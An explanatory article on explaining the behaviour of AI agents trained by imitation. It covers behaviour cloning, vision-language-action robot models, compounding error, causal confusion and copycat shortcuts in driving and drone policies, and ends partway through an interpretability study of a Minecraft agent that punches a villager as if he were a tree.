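# Explaining the behaviour of AI agents trained by imitation

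## How agents learn from demonstrations, and what explaining them would mean

Imitation learning trains a machine to act by having it copy recorded examples of an expert at work. The expert can be a person driving a car, an operator moving a robot arm by remote control, a chess player or the author of a text. Developers use it when it is easy to demonstrate a task but hard to define a numerical score for doing it well. Gripping an object is the usual example. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) lists applications including a self-driving vehicle from 1988, early work on helicopter flight, present-day robots, game players and the training of language models on text.

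An agent trained by imitation ends up acting in situations that its demonstrations don't cover. Its actions there can surprise its developers, because they chose the examples and the training procedure but didn't write the rule that connects what the agent observes to what it does. Explaining the agent's behaviour means finding out something about that rule.

### Behaviour cloning

Researchers call the rule a policy. It is a function that takes in an observation and outputs an action, or a probability for each possible action. Today it is almost always a neural network. The observation may be camera images together with the positions of a robot's joints, the moves of a chess game so far, or a conversation. A demonstration is a recording of the expert doing the task once, as a sequence of observations and actions (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and so on). A rollout is one complete run of the policy in its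 environment.

Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning and the most widely used. It breaks the demonstrations up into single pairs of observation and action, and trains the policy to predict the action from the observation. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, write the objective in this form:

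maximise over π:  Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ)

Here π(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability that the policy π gives to the expert's action aₜ after the observation oₜ, and the sum runs over every pair in the demonstrations. A policy that gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9 scores −0.11 on that pair, and one that gives it 0.01 scores −4.6, so training raises the probability of the expert's actions. The sum does not take into account whether the task succeeded or why the expert chose each action.

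Language models fit the same formula, with the text so far as the observation and the next piece of text as the action. In *Position*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2024) describe predicting the next action as the primary pretraining objective for decision-making agents generally.

### How developers build a present-day agent

Few agents now start from demonstrations alone. In July 2023 Google announced RT-2. It took a language model that also handles images and trained it to output robot actions directly. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, compares RT-2's place in robotics to GPT-3's among language models. Systems like RT-2 are called vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Their networks are first trained on a great many images and texts from the web, so they can connect the word "toaster" with the look of a toaster before they are trained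 on any robot data.

Most current VLAs have two parts, which *DiMaS* (2026) describes in general form. The backbone, an image-and-text model, takes in the camera images, the written instruction and the state of the robot's joints. The action expert, a smaller network, produces the movement. Its input includes the backbone's activations, the numbers the backbone computes internally while processing the images and instruction. The action expert starts with random numbers in place of an action and refines them over several passes into a usable action.

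*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that has a backbone of 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and an action expert of 860 million. The action expert produces 50 steps of movement at once, called an "action chunk", in five refining passes. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of those steps before it switches to a newer chunk. Most of the company's robots run at 50 steps a second, so the arm moves for 0.3 to 0.5 seconds using actions computed from an older image.

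Ai and colleagues stop the action expert's training signal from altering the backbone. The backbone learns instead from a separate task, predicting the actions in a text-like code. This matters for explaining such a model because the backbone's representations and the action expert's use of them come from two different training signals.

Training often continues after a policy has learned to copy demonstrations. Physical Intelligence observes that VLAs readily succeed at a task some of the time, but that making them succeed reliably is much harder. Training a policy to copy its own rollouts would only teach it to repeat its mistakes. The company therefore has people step in with corrections, and it uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy according to how well its actions turn out. Later models can then imitate the resulting behaviour. The training data of π0.7 include rollouts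 by earlier models that had gone through reinforcement learning, along with failed attempts, videos of people doing tasks and material from the web. The model therefore imitates bad performances as well as good ones, and labels on the robot recordings distinguish them by giving the speed of the attempt, its quality from 1 to 5 and whether a mistake occurred. In use, the developers always ask for quality 5 and no mistakes.

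Language-model assistants go through comparable stages, with pretraining on internet text followed by further training on human instructions and preferences. Work on robots and work on language models has begun to overlap. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest robot model, a vision-language-action model (VLA), in November. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that in September an OpenAI employee connected the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes, and that after five iterations it painted a very good Golden Gate Bridge.

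### Why the developers do not know the rule

The objective of behaviour cloning sets conditions on the policy only at the observations that occur in the demonstrations. Take a robot whose recordings all show food going from a fridge to a microwave, each time with an instruction to that effect. One rule that fits is to do what the sentence asks. Another is to move food from the fridge to the microwave whenever the two appliances are in view. Both rules can give every recorded action the same probability, so both get the same score, and further training on the same recordings will not separate them. The second rule rests on a shortcut, a cue that goes with the right action in the demonstrations without being the reason for it. (When a policy treats such a cue as the cause of the expert's action, researchers speak of causal confusion.)

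Ai and colleagues ran almost exactly this test. Their recordings showed food being moved from the fridge to the microwave but never the reverse, so they asked the robot to take food out of the microwave and put it in the fridge. In a second task, they asked it to put dishes in the trash and trash in the dish bin. The company's earlier models struggled with both tasks. π0.7 did much better, though on the fridge task it depended on a separate model that generated pictures of the intended result. The difference these pictures made suggests that the sentence alone still had rather little influence compared with the familiar scene.

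Which of several equally well-fitting rules a model learns depends on things that developers control only loosely, such as the network's design, its pretraining and its random starting values. Larger and more varied datasets rule out many of the bad rules, but it is harder to know what those datasets contain. Ai and colleagues concede that they cannot say definitively which of their test tasks the model had "seen". They had recorded no robot cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, yet π0.7 loaded a sweet potato into one when given step-by-step spoken guidance. The Decoder then pointed to a clip in DROID, one of the public datasets in the training mix, in which a different robot arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside. The company calls those recordings "quite different" from what its own robot did. Watching the robot again will not resolve the disagreement, since both accounts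 predict the same successful run.

The researchers themselves sound uncertain. One of them, Ashwin Balakrishna, says in a story carried by BusinessGhana that he used to be able to guess what a model could do from knowing the data, but that in recent months it has "genuinely surprised" him. Live in the Future quotes his colleague Lucy Shi as saying, "It's very hard to track down where the knowledge is coming from."

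Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those in which the policy is used. It affects software agents as much as robots. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, give the example of an agent fine-tuned only on Delta Air Lines' website that then has to book a seat on Frontier's, where the prices, seat map and payment steps all work differently.

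### Compounding error

A policy can also cause distribution shift through its own actions, even in a familiar place. When a car drifts slightly to the right, its camera shows a view that is rare in a good driver's recordings. The policy's next action is then less reliable, and the car may drift further.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the classic bound on the damage from a policy's mistakes, which comes from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. If the policy chooses wrongly with probability ε at the observations the expert would meet, the task lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1, then the policy's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. This is because there are T occasions for a mistake, each mistake has probability ε, and a mistake can spoil up to T steps.

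With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100 mistakes, one for every step of the run, so it guarantees nothing for a policy that is right 99% of the time on the recordings. That is the worst case. Ross and colleagues also quote a milder example from Kääriäinen (2006), in which a program learns to predict each symbol of a sequence from the correct previous one, then must predict from its own output. One error makes the following symbols wrong until a second error cancels it. Their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 steps.

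Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run that policy and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert label each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
4. Add the labelled situations to the dataset, train again on all of it, and repeat.

If the resulting policy errs with probability ε in the situations it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, the example gives at most one expected mistake instead of a hundred. This comparison slightly favours DAgger, because the two values of ε refer to different situations and a 1% error rate may be harder to achieve in those the policy reaches itself. If no expert could recover from a mistake, u can be as large as T and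 the advantage disappears. DAgger also needs an expert available throughout training, which is too expensive for many tasks.

Later theory has replaced the quadratic bound with a less pessimistic one in some settings and made it more precise in others. Foster and colleagues show that the shortfall against a deterministic expert grows only in proportion to T when the imitator is trained with the logarithmic objective given above and uses one network for all steps. If the total reward for a run stays fixed regardless of its length, the shortfall need not grow with T at all. The proof assumes that the network can represent the expert's own rule. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, longer tasks did not make the imitator worse.

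The worst case is much worse when actions are continuous quantities, such as the force on a joint. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even where small disturbances would die away if left alone. The proof uses the same ambiguity as the fridge and microwave example. It constructs two physical systems, each with its own expert, that the demonstrations cannot tell apart. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. A learner that imitates closely has to settle on one way of acting, and no choice keeps both systems stable. The proof shows that such systems exist, but not how common they are. The walking robot of Foster and colleagues also had continuous actions and showed no such growth.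 Simchowitz and colleagues also find ways to avoid the problem, including demonstrations that cover a wider range of situations and policies that commit to action chunks.

### Imitators that outplay their teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that an imitator cannot, on average, beat the best of the people it copies if its policy reproduces the mixture of their habits and it draws its actions at random from that mixture.

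A policy that always takes its most likely action can make fewer mistakes than the players it learned from. Suppose that in one chess position 60% of players find the good move and the other 40% are spread over a dozen blunders. A policy that samples from what it has learned will blunder there 40% of the time, while one that takes its most likely action will always play the good move, because that is the players' most common choice. This holds even if every player in the data blunders in some other position.

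Zhang and colleagues tested this with games from the online chess site Lichess. They trained three models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models received the moves and result of each game as text, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish. Their performance depended on the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its moves. At a temperature of 1, the model draws from the probabilities it has learned, and near 0 it plays its most likely move. At 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Over all positions in the 1000 model's games, its average chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, rose only from 37.8% to 40.0%.

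The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity. A player rated 1000 plays roughly like a 1500 player who makes additional random mistakes, and voting removes random mistakes. A 1500 player does not differ from a 2000 player in this way, presumably because players at that level share more of their mistakes, which voting preserves. Consistent with this explanation, moves in common positions vary less as the rating limit rises, but Zhang and colleagues could measure this only in positions that recur more than a hundred times, which excludes most of the middle game.

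This means we can't rely on explaining an imitator's behaviour by finding the demonstrator it resembles, because there may be no such demonstrator.

### Four questions

Suppose we tell the kitchen robot to move a bowl of soup from the microwave to the fridge, and it opens the fridge and reaches in for a carton. Someone who asks "Why did it do that?" could want at least four different things.

An explanation can identify which part of the input mattered. An experimenter can cover the fridge in the camera image, or reword the instruction, and watch whether the arm moves differently. This doesn't require access to the network.

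An explanation of a robot arm's movement can aim to identify the internal computation that produced it. One method is activation injection, which replaces the activations in one run with those recorded in another. If activations from a run with a different instruction make the arm do what it did in that run, they carry the information that caused the difference in behaviour. In steering, a related method, the experimenter adds something to the activations, or fixes or removes part of them, to push behaviour in a chosen direction. Because single activations seldom have a readable meaning, some researchers first use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that expresses the activations as a few active features out of many.

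People may also ask which training recordings made the robot behave as it does, as in the disagreement over the air fryer. Influence functions estimate how the behaviour would change if one demonstration had been given more or less weight in training.

Lastly, one can ask what reason the agent gives. Many agents now write a reasoning trace before they act, which is presented as the reason for the action. This explanation is the easiest to obtain but the least reliable. The model learned to write these traces largely as it learned to act, by training on examples, and nothing in that training guarantees that the trace and the action have the same cause.

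These questions can have very different answers that are all true. The robot may have reached for the carton because of the fridge in the image, through certain activations in the backbone, and it may have learned to do so from a few hundred recordings made in one kitchen. Its trace may still be about soup.

### Two tests for an explanation

If an explanation names a cause, changing that cause should change the behaviour. If seeing the fridge in the picture causes the agent to reach, then hiding the fridge should stop the reaching, and rewording the instruction should not. This test can mislead when the intervention creates a situation unlike anything in training, such as a grey rectangle where the fridge was or a set of activations that no real image would produce. The policy may then change its behaviour simply because the situation is unfamiliar.

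A second test is whether the explanation predicts what the agent does in cases that weren't used to find it. If the fridge hypothesis is right, the robot should obey the same sentence in a room whose appliances were never part of a fixed routine. Prediction alone isn't enough either, because a cue that merely accompanies the cause will predict well until one occurs without the other.

Lazzati and colleagues show that a widely accepted explanation can fail when tested. Policies that carry out action chunks, which are sequences of actions chosen together, do better than policies that choose a new action at every step. Roboticists had a plausible explanation: people move in smooth, connected sequences, and a policy that commits to a sequence can reproduce them. To test this, Lazzati and colleagues used Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. They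 took a policy trained to predict 20 actions ahead and ran it without chunks, so that it chose a new action at every step, but from an observation several steps old. The policy no longer committed to sequences, yet it succeeded at least as often as before.

The gain on those tasks came from the delay. The human operators' actions were easiest to predict from what the camera had shown ten steps earlier. In other settings, delay did not account for the whole gain. Lazzati and colleagues traced the rest to a kind of averaging, since a chunked policy amounts to a collection of policies that each look back a different number of steps. A policy they ran with randomly varying delays matched chunking in every setting they tried, both in simulation and on real robots.

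The old story was plausible in the sense used in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it describes what actually produced the behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people's judgements of how good an explanation looks cannot measure its faithfulness, and that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Plausibility and faithfulness are especially easy to confuse when explaining an imitator, because it behaves much like a person and we readily think of the reasons a person would have had.

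### Linear probes

The linear probe is a common tool for looking inside a network. The researcher runs the policy on many inputs, records the activations h at some layer, and labels each input with a fact, such as whether the fridge door is open. They then fit a linear predictor, w·h + b, to the labels and test it on inputs left out of the fit. If it predicts well, the fact is decodable at that layer.

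Information that a probe can decode from a network's activations may have no effect on behaviour. The activations are computed from the input, and they retain much of its content simply because no later step has removed it. Suppose the open door shifts the activations h along a direction v, and the next layer begins by multiplying h by a matrix M for which Mv = 0. The probe can detect the shift perfectly, but Mh is the same whether the door is open or shut. If the network has no other route for this information, it cannot affect the action. In a VLA, the gap between what a probe can decode and what affects behaviour can be even wider, because the probe may succeed on the backbone while the action expert produces the movement.

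A failed probe is weak evidence too, because the network may hold the fact in a form that no linear predictor can extract. To show that the policy uses the fact, the researcher has to change the activations along v and see whether the arm moves differently.

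## Driving policies that copy their own previous action

In one example, two driving policies are trained on the same recordings of a human driver. One receives the view from the driver's seat, including the windshield and dashboard, while the other receives the same view with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's recorded actions well, but only the second drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever someone presses the brake, and the first policy has learned to brake when the light is on. Since the light comes on only after braking has begun, this policy has no cue to start braking.

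This is a thought experiment from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). In it, a policy does worse after its developers give it more information, which is the usual symptom of causal confusion. Researchers have since found this symptom in many trained policies, and the misleading cue is usually some trace of the previous action.

### An effect that looks like a cause

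Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road and the driver brakes. A moment later, the brake light is on because the driver braked, and the driver is still braking because the pedestrian is still there. The light and the braking occur together in the recordings, although the light has no influence on the driver. Their common cause, which statisticians call a confounder, is the combination of the previous state and the previous action. The light is a nuisance variable, an input that predicts the expert's action without affecting it.

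An intervention can show whether one variable affects another or only predicts it. In the recorded frames where the dashboard light is on, the driver is nearly always braking, so P(brake | light on) is close to 1. If a mechanic rewired the dashboard to switch the light on at random moments, the driver would still watch the road and would brake no more often than usual. In causal notation, the probability of braking under this intervention is P(brake | do(light on)). Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* that the operation do(X = x) sets X to a fixed value, so that its usual causes no longer affect it.

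When a policy starts driving, it makes a similar change, though nobody planned it. The light now depends on the policy's braking instead of the expert's, so the old connection between the light and the pedestrian no longer holds. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a model can predict the expert's action correctly under every such intervention only if it has identified the true causes of that action.

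Recordings alone may not reveal those causes. In MountainCar, a simulated task in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, the expert's action depends on two quantities. de Haan and colleagues added the previous action as a third input and measured how much information each carried about the expert's next action. The two real causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the previous action carried 0.654. A standard statistical check tests whether an input remains informative once the previous state and action are known. All three figures then fell below 0.03 bits, because the car's present state follows exactly from its previous state and action. Anyone relying on this check would have wrongly concluded that nothing in the input caused the expert's behaviour.

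### Why training favours copying

In a hypothetical log of 1,000 steps, the driver starts or stops braking 20 times. The rule "repeat the last action" is wrong only at those 20 steps, so it is right 98% of the time. A rule that brakes for pedestrians but misjudges them on 5% of steps is right 95% of the time. The behaviour-cloning objective also ranks copying higher. If each rule gives its chosen action a probability equal to its accuracy, copying scores about −98 over the whole log and the pedestrian rule scores about −199.

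On the road, a copying policy that sets off without braking never starts to brake. If it instead samples its actions from the probabilities it has learned, it starts braking after 50 steps on average, whether or not anyone is in the way. Testing it on a held-out part of the log would not reveal the fault, because copying is right 98% of the time there too. A large network could copy on most steps and use the road to predict when the action changes, which would score better than either rule, but only 20 steps in 1,000 train it to do so.

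de Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the input of five tasks: MountainCar, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the games, the action appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. For comparison, they trained identical networks on the same demonstrations without that information. All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. Without the previous action, they approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew. With it, they needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never managed it. In Pong, the policy that saw the number predicted the expert better than its counterpart did and played worse.

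De Haan and colleagues reproduce driving results from Wang and colleagues (2019), in which nobody had deliberately added a cue. The policies drove in the video game Grand Theft Auto V using an overhead view, with or without a record of the car's past positions.

| Input | Perplexity on held-out recordings | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
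| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity as usually defined cannot fall below 1, so these figures are probably its logarithm. The policy with history predicted better than the one without, but it covered little more than half the distance and collided about twice as often. The collision counts varied widely, with a spread of 5.72 around the figure of 6.49. The table also doesn't show which part of the history did the harm, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of what causes it.

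### Searching for the true causes

To find out which inputs a policy ought to use, de Haan and colleagues train one network that can act on any subset of them. They attach an on/off switch to each of the n inputs and write the switches as a list G of zeros and ones. The policy is

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

where X ⊙ G sets every switched-off input to zero. The network f also receives G, so it can tell an absent input from one that happens to be zero. During training the switches change at random. The result is a graph-parameterised policy, in effect 2ⁿ policies in one network, each corresponding to a different hypothesis about what causes the expert's actions.

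The next step is to test the hypotheses, either by running the policy with different switch settings and recording the total reward of each run, or by finding situations where the policy's actions differ most between settings and asking the expert what to do there. Three inputs give only eight settings, but describing the picture takes 30 numbers in Pong, which gives about a billion settings, and 50 in UpNDown. de Haan and colleagues therefore give each input a weight, score a setting by adding up the weights of the inputs it includes, and fit the weights to the settings tried so far. This makes the search feasible by assuming that each input helps or hurts independently of the others.

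On MountainCar and Hopper, the search found the true causes within tens of runs. DAgger, which also relies on an expert's labels, needed hundreds of expert answers on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. In Pong, the researchers also checked the answer by randomising the inputs the search had rejected and turning the result back into pictures. The number in the corner changed or became unreadable, while the ball and paddles stayed where they were.

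Asking the expert did not work on the Atari games, so there the method has to run the policy and measure its reward. Developers often choose imitation because they have no reward to measure. The method also needs each input to correspond to a separate fact. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the three MountainCar inputs together by a fixed rotation, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert answers. Camera images also mix separate facts together, so a second network has to separate them first.

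Pfrommer and colleagues' method needs no rewards or further questions to the expert, only control over how each demonstration starts. If the experimenter places the pedestrian at random, the driver's braking will depend on that placement, but the dashboard light at the first step will not, because nobody has braked yet. Their algorithm masks inputs that show no such link. They prove that it never masks a true cause if, among other conditions, the expert ignores spurious cues and follows the same rule throughout. They tested it on two simple simulated systems.

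### Cars that stay stopped

Developers can cover a dashboard light, but a driving policy needs to know its own speed to decide whether to accelerate. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found that this input creates what they call the inertia problem. A car waiting at a red light has zero speed, and in almost every such frame the expert keeps it still. The policy learns that a stopped car stays stopped. It then stops too often and has trouble setting off again. (Present-day image-and-text models lean on speed as well: *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) found that a false speed reading misled them even when they could see the road.)

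Codevilla and colleagues trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving in the simulator CARLA. They counted the runs that failed because the car sat still, without touching the throttle, for at least the last eight seconds. The share of these failures grew with the amount of data. In most conditions, the policies trained on 10 hours performed best. Ordinary driving consists mostly of a few simple behaviours, so extra hours add many more frames of waiting and few new examples of setting off.

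One remedy was to make the network also predict the car's speed from the image, which encourages it to pick up visual signs of motion. In an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but some cars still got stuck. Chance also affected how the models failed. Of two models that differed only in their random initialization, one ran into other vehicles and the other stopped when nothing was in the way.

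### The copycat problem

A policy can infer its last action even when that action is not an input. Two successive camera frames show how the car moved, and so roughly what the driver did. Wen, Lin and colleagues named this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). They expected it wherever an expert's actions change slowly and can be inferred from the observation history.

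Their test for copying needs no access to the network. They trained a small predictor to guess a policy's next action from its previous nine actions alone, once for the expert and once for the imitator. The imitator was easier to predict on all six simulated robots. The prediction error for the expert was about 8 times that for the imitator on Hopper and 38 times on a simulated humanoid. This fits the videos, in which a two-legged walker fell because its right knee kept repeating the same movement instead of bending, and some imitators of a running robot never left their starting position. Imitators that were more predictable relative to the expert also tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward, although six robots are few for a correlation.

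Withholding the history would have made matters worse, because these policies saw joint positions but no velocities. On five of the six robots, two frames worked better than one. Wen and colleagues trained a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, and trained the policy to prevent this. The second network also received the correct next action, so the policy lost only the information about the past that was irrelevant to the next action. On Hopper, the reward rose from 293 to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. The method of de Haan and colleagues reached only 145 there, probably because it could not separate the inputs properly. DAgger with 1,000 expert answers reached 1,120. The new method brought no significant improvement on tasks with camera images.

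*Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) gives the most direct evidence yet of copying, from a drone flying through simulated forests. The policy learned from about 5.5 million frames of an expert's flights. Its typical error on held-out frames was 0.02 metres per second, but it failed all 60 of its missions. Its inputs included the last velocity command sent to the drone. Replacing that command with one from another frame changed the policy's output by 0.85 metres per second, while replacing the camera image or the goal changed it by 0.01.

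The unfamiliar mixture of inputs is unlikely to explain this, because the output moved close to the expert's action in the frame the command came from. When Lee then removed the last command from the input, the policy instead copied the drone's measured velocity, which carries nearly the same information.

Human gaze can also help direct a policy to the right part of its input. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where people looked while they played 15 Atari games and drove in CARLA. During training, they penalised the network when its activations were concentrated elsewhere in the image. This improved on plain behaviour cloning by an average of 13.0% in the unaltered games and 27.1% when the previous action was displayed on screen. In Q*bert, displaying the action cut the cloned policy's score from 8,646 to 3,597, and gaze training raised it to 5,840. The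 driving score improved by about 8%. But eye tracking can only mark places in an image, and information about the previous action is often in the change between frames or in a separate speed input. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say their method is not designed for the copycat problem.

### Causal confusion or covariate shift

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, accept that policies copy their previous actions but reject the causal explanation. They argue that a confounder misleads a learner when it is hidden, and in these experiments the data include the previous state and action. Behaviour cloning would find the expert's rule if it had unlimited recordings covering every situation and a network able to represent that rule. They attribute the failures to covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the right response to each input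 stays the same. The policy causes this shift itself, since one wrong decision to brake makes the next one more likely.

In the braking log, a pedestrian is ahead and the light is still off at ten of the 20 switches, and the road is clear and the light is still on at the other ten. These steps record both the road and the right action, so enough of them would teach a flexible network to watch the road. Spencer and colleagues propose running the policy in a simulator, finding which recorded situations it reaches more often than the expert did, and weighting those more heavily in training. A car that never brakes would often have a pedestrian ahead and the light off, so the ten recorded steps of that kind would gain weight. They prove that the policy's shortfall relative to the expert then grows only in proportion to the length of the task, without further questions to the expert, as long as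 the expert sometimes visits every situation the policy gets into.

They also report that plain behaviour cloning comes close to the expert on standard benchmarks, with a reward of −107.8 against the expert's −99.6 on MountainCar and 3,258 against 3,554 on Hopper. It also gave reasonable results when they used better optimisation and different networks to repeat experiments in which de Haan and colleagues had found it weak. They concede that a confounder the learner really cannot see would do harm even with unlimited data. An example is a human driver who brakes on hearing a horn while being recorded by a camera without a microphone.

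More recent work on robot arms supports the emphasis on coverage. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to type a seven-digit code, which requires it to keep track of the buttons it has already pressed. When they also trained the network to report how many it had pressed, it became more accurate on new expert recordings, but its accuracy on the arm's own rollouts fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. Learning to report the right fact did not protect the policy, because the network had learned it from too narrow a range of histories. Replacing the full history with a few key moments, such as each button press, did help, because it made clumsy and expert attempts look alike to the policy.

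The drone results are harder to fit into this account. Lee widened the training data with DAgger, and the success rate rose from zero to 21.1%. A second round of DAgger gave 12.8%, and four further variants, including some aimed at the shortcut, reached at most 15.6%. The policies still copied the last command on the expert's frames, so wider coverage had clearly not removed the shortcut. Lee trained each variant only once, so the differences between rounds may be partly luck.

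The two sides disagree more about terminology than about the facts. De Haan and colleagues also say that the shortcut causes harm only when the situations change. Spencer and colleagues are right that better data could in principle fix the problem if everything is observed. But identifying the cue that a given policy uses now still takes an intervention like the drone test.

### Copying as the exact solution

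More data would not remove the shortcut in a case described in November by Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*. They leave a large pretrained robot model unchanged and add a small network that learns to correct it. Whenever the model is about to fail, an operator takes over. The small network trains on the difference between the operator's action and the one the model had proposed:

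correction = operator's action − proposed action

If the small network receives the proposed action as an input, it can learn to cancel the proposal. Suppose the operator moves the gripper 2 mm to the right. The correct label is −3 mm if the model proposed 5 mm and −5 mm if it proposed 7 mm. The network can fit both labels by reversing the proposal's sign and adding 2 mm. Adding this correction to the proposal leaves only the operator's 2 mm, so the small network has to work out the whole action from the images.

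Guo and colleagues prove that, for any training set, learning the correction with the proposal as an input is the same problem as cloning the operator from scratch. The proof does not carry over to a car that repeats its last action, because it relies on the proposal being part of the label. The car's last action only predicts the label, and copying it fails whenever the action changes. The proof also does not show that the resulting policy must be bad, since cloning from scratch can work with enough data and a large enough network. But a small network trained on a few corrections has neither, and it gets no help from the large model it was meant to improve.

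Their solution is to withhold the proposed action and supply only the size of the proposed movement. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the original model succeeded 57.5% of the time and the corrected model 95.0%. Restoring the proposed action as an input reduced success to 40.0%, lower than the original model, although the pads covered more of the target on average than the original model's. In many of the failures, the gripper hovered over the target, moving slightly back and forth until time ran out.

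## A Minecraft agent that attacks a villager as if he were a tree

In the video game Minecraft, players explore a world of blocks, chop trees for wood and craft tools from what they collect. An agent called VPT (Video PreTraining) learned to play it largely by imitating people. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) put a villager in brown clothes where a tree's trunk would be, with leaves above him. VPT punched him to death in roughly 30% of episodes. It seems to have been misled by something in the scene, unlike the driving policies, which were misled by their own past actions.

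### How VPT learned to play

The web has many videos of people playing Minecraft, but they don't show which keys the players pressed. For *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) paid contractors to play while software recorded their keys and mouse. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a model to infer each action from the frames before and after it. Inferring an action is easier than choosing one because the later frames show its effect. The model got 90.6% of key presses right on held-out recordings. Baker and colleagues used the model to label about 70,000 hours of web video, then trained the VPT agent on the labelled video by behaviour cloning.

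Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The version that Jucys and colleagues studied has 250 million parameters. By their count, it had over 230,000 in-game hours of reinforcement learning, slightly more than the 1.3 million ten-minute episodes that Baker and colleagues give. It gets an iron pickaxe in about 80% of episodes, diamonds in 20% and the diamond pickaxe in 2%. Human players with the same goal got them in 57%, 15% and 12% of episodes.

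### A long task and a short memory

VPT receives 20 frames a second and keeps the last 128, which is 6.4 seconds of play. When it succeeds in making a diamond pickaxe, it takes 3 to 10 minutes. It therefore has to infer which stage it has reached without a record of most of what it did.

The screen shows part of what VPT needs to choose its next step. If the row of items at the bottom includes a stone pickaxe but no iron one, the next step is to find iron. But VPT can still do this when the items are in a part of the inventory visible only with the menu open, so Jucys and colleagues suspected that it uses its memory too.

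To see how, they plotted its attention. VPT has 64 attention heads, each of which combines information from the frames in memory. In simplified form, a head computes

output = Σ wᵢvᵢ,  with wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σ exp(q·kⱼ)

where vᵢ is the information taken from frame i, and the weight wᵢ depends on how well that frame's key kᵢ matches the present query q. The weights add up to 1. An attention map shows them over time.

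The maps showed large weights on the last three or four frames and on a few older key-frames, such as the moment a block of dirt broke or a message about a new stone pickaxe appeared. Jucys and colleagues suggest that VPT uses the recent frames to track what is happening now and the key-frames to track which stage it has reached. They call this speculative. A large weight shows that a head drew on a frame, but the action may not have depended on that frame. Some patterns don't depend on what the frames contain. One head attended to every fourth frame, even when the researchers fed VPT the same image 1,000 times.

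They also erased the memory at every step. VPT then barely managed to reach a tree and chop one log, and it never crafted anything. VPT needs its memory, but this test removed the recent frames together with the key-frames. A better test of their suggestion would be to delete a single key-frame and see whether VPT loses its place.

### Switching off attention outputs

Ablation means removing part of a network to see what changes. Each of VPT's attention heads produces 128 numbers, 8,192 in all. Jucys and colleagues recorded a 300-frame episode in which VPT ran to the villager, punched him for a few seconds and then looked up to chop the logs above. They replayed the episode with each of the 8,192 numbers set to zero in turn, on every frame, and measured how the probability of attacking changed. Replaying the frames without ablation always gives the same action probabilities, so any difference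 must come from the ablation.

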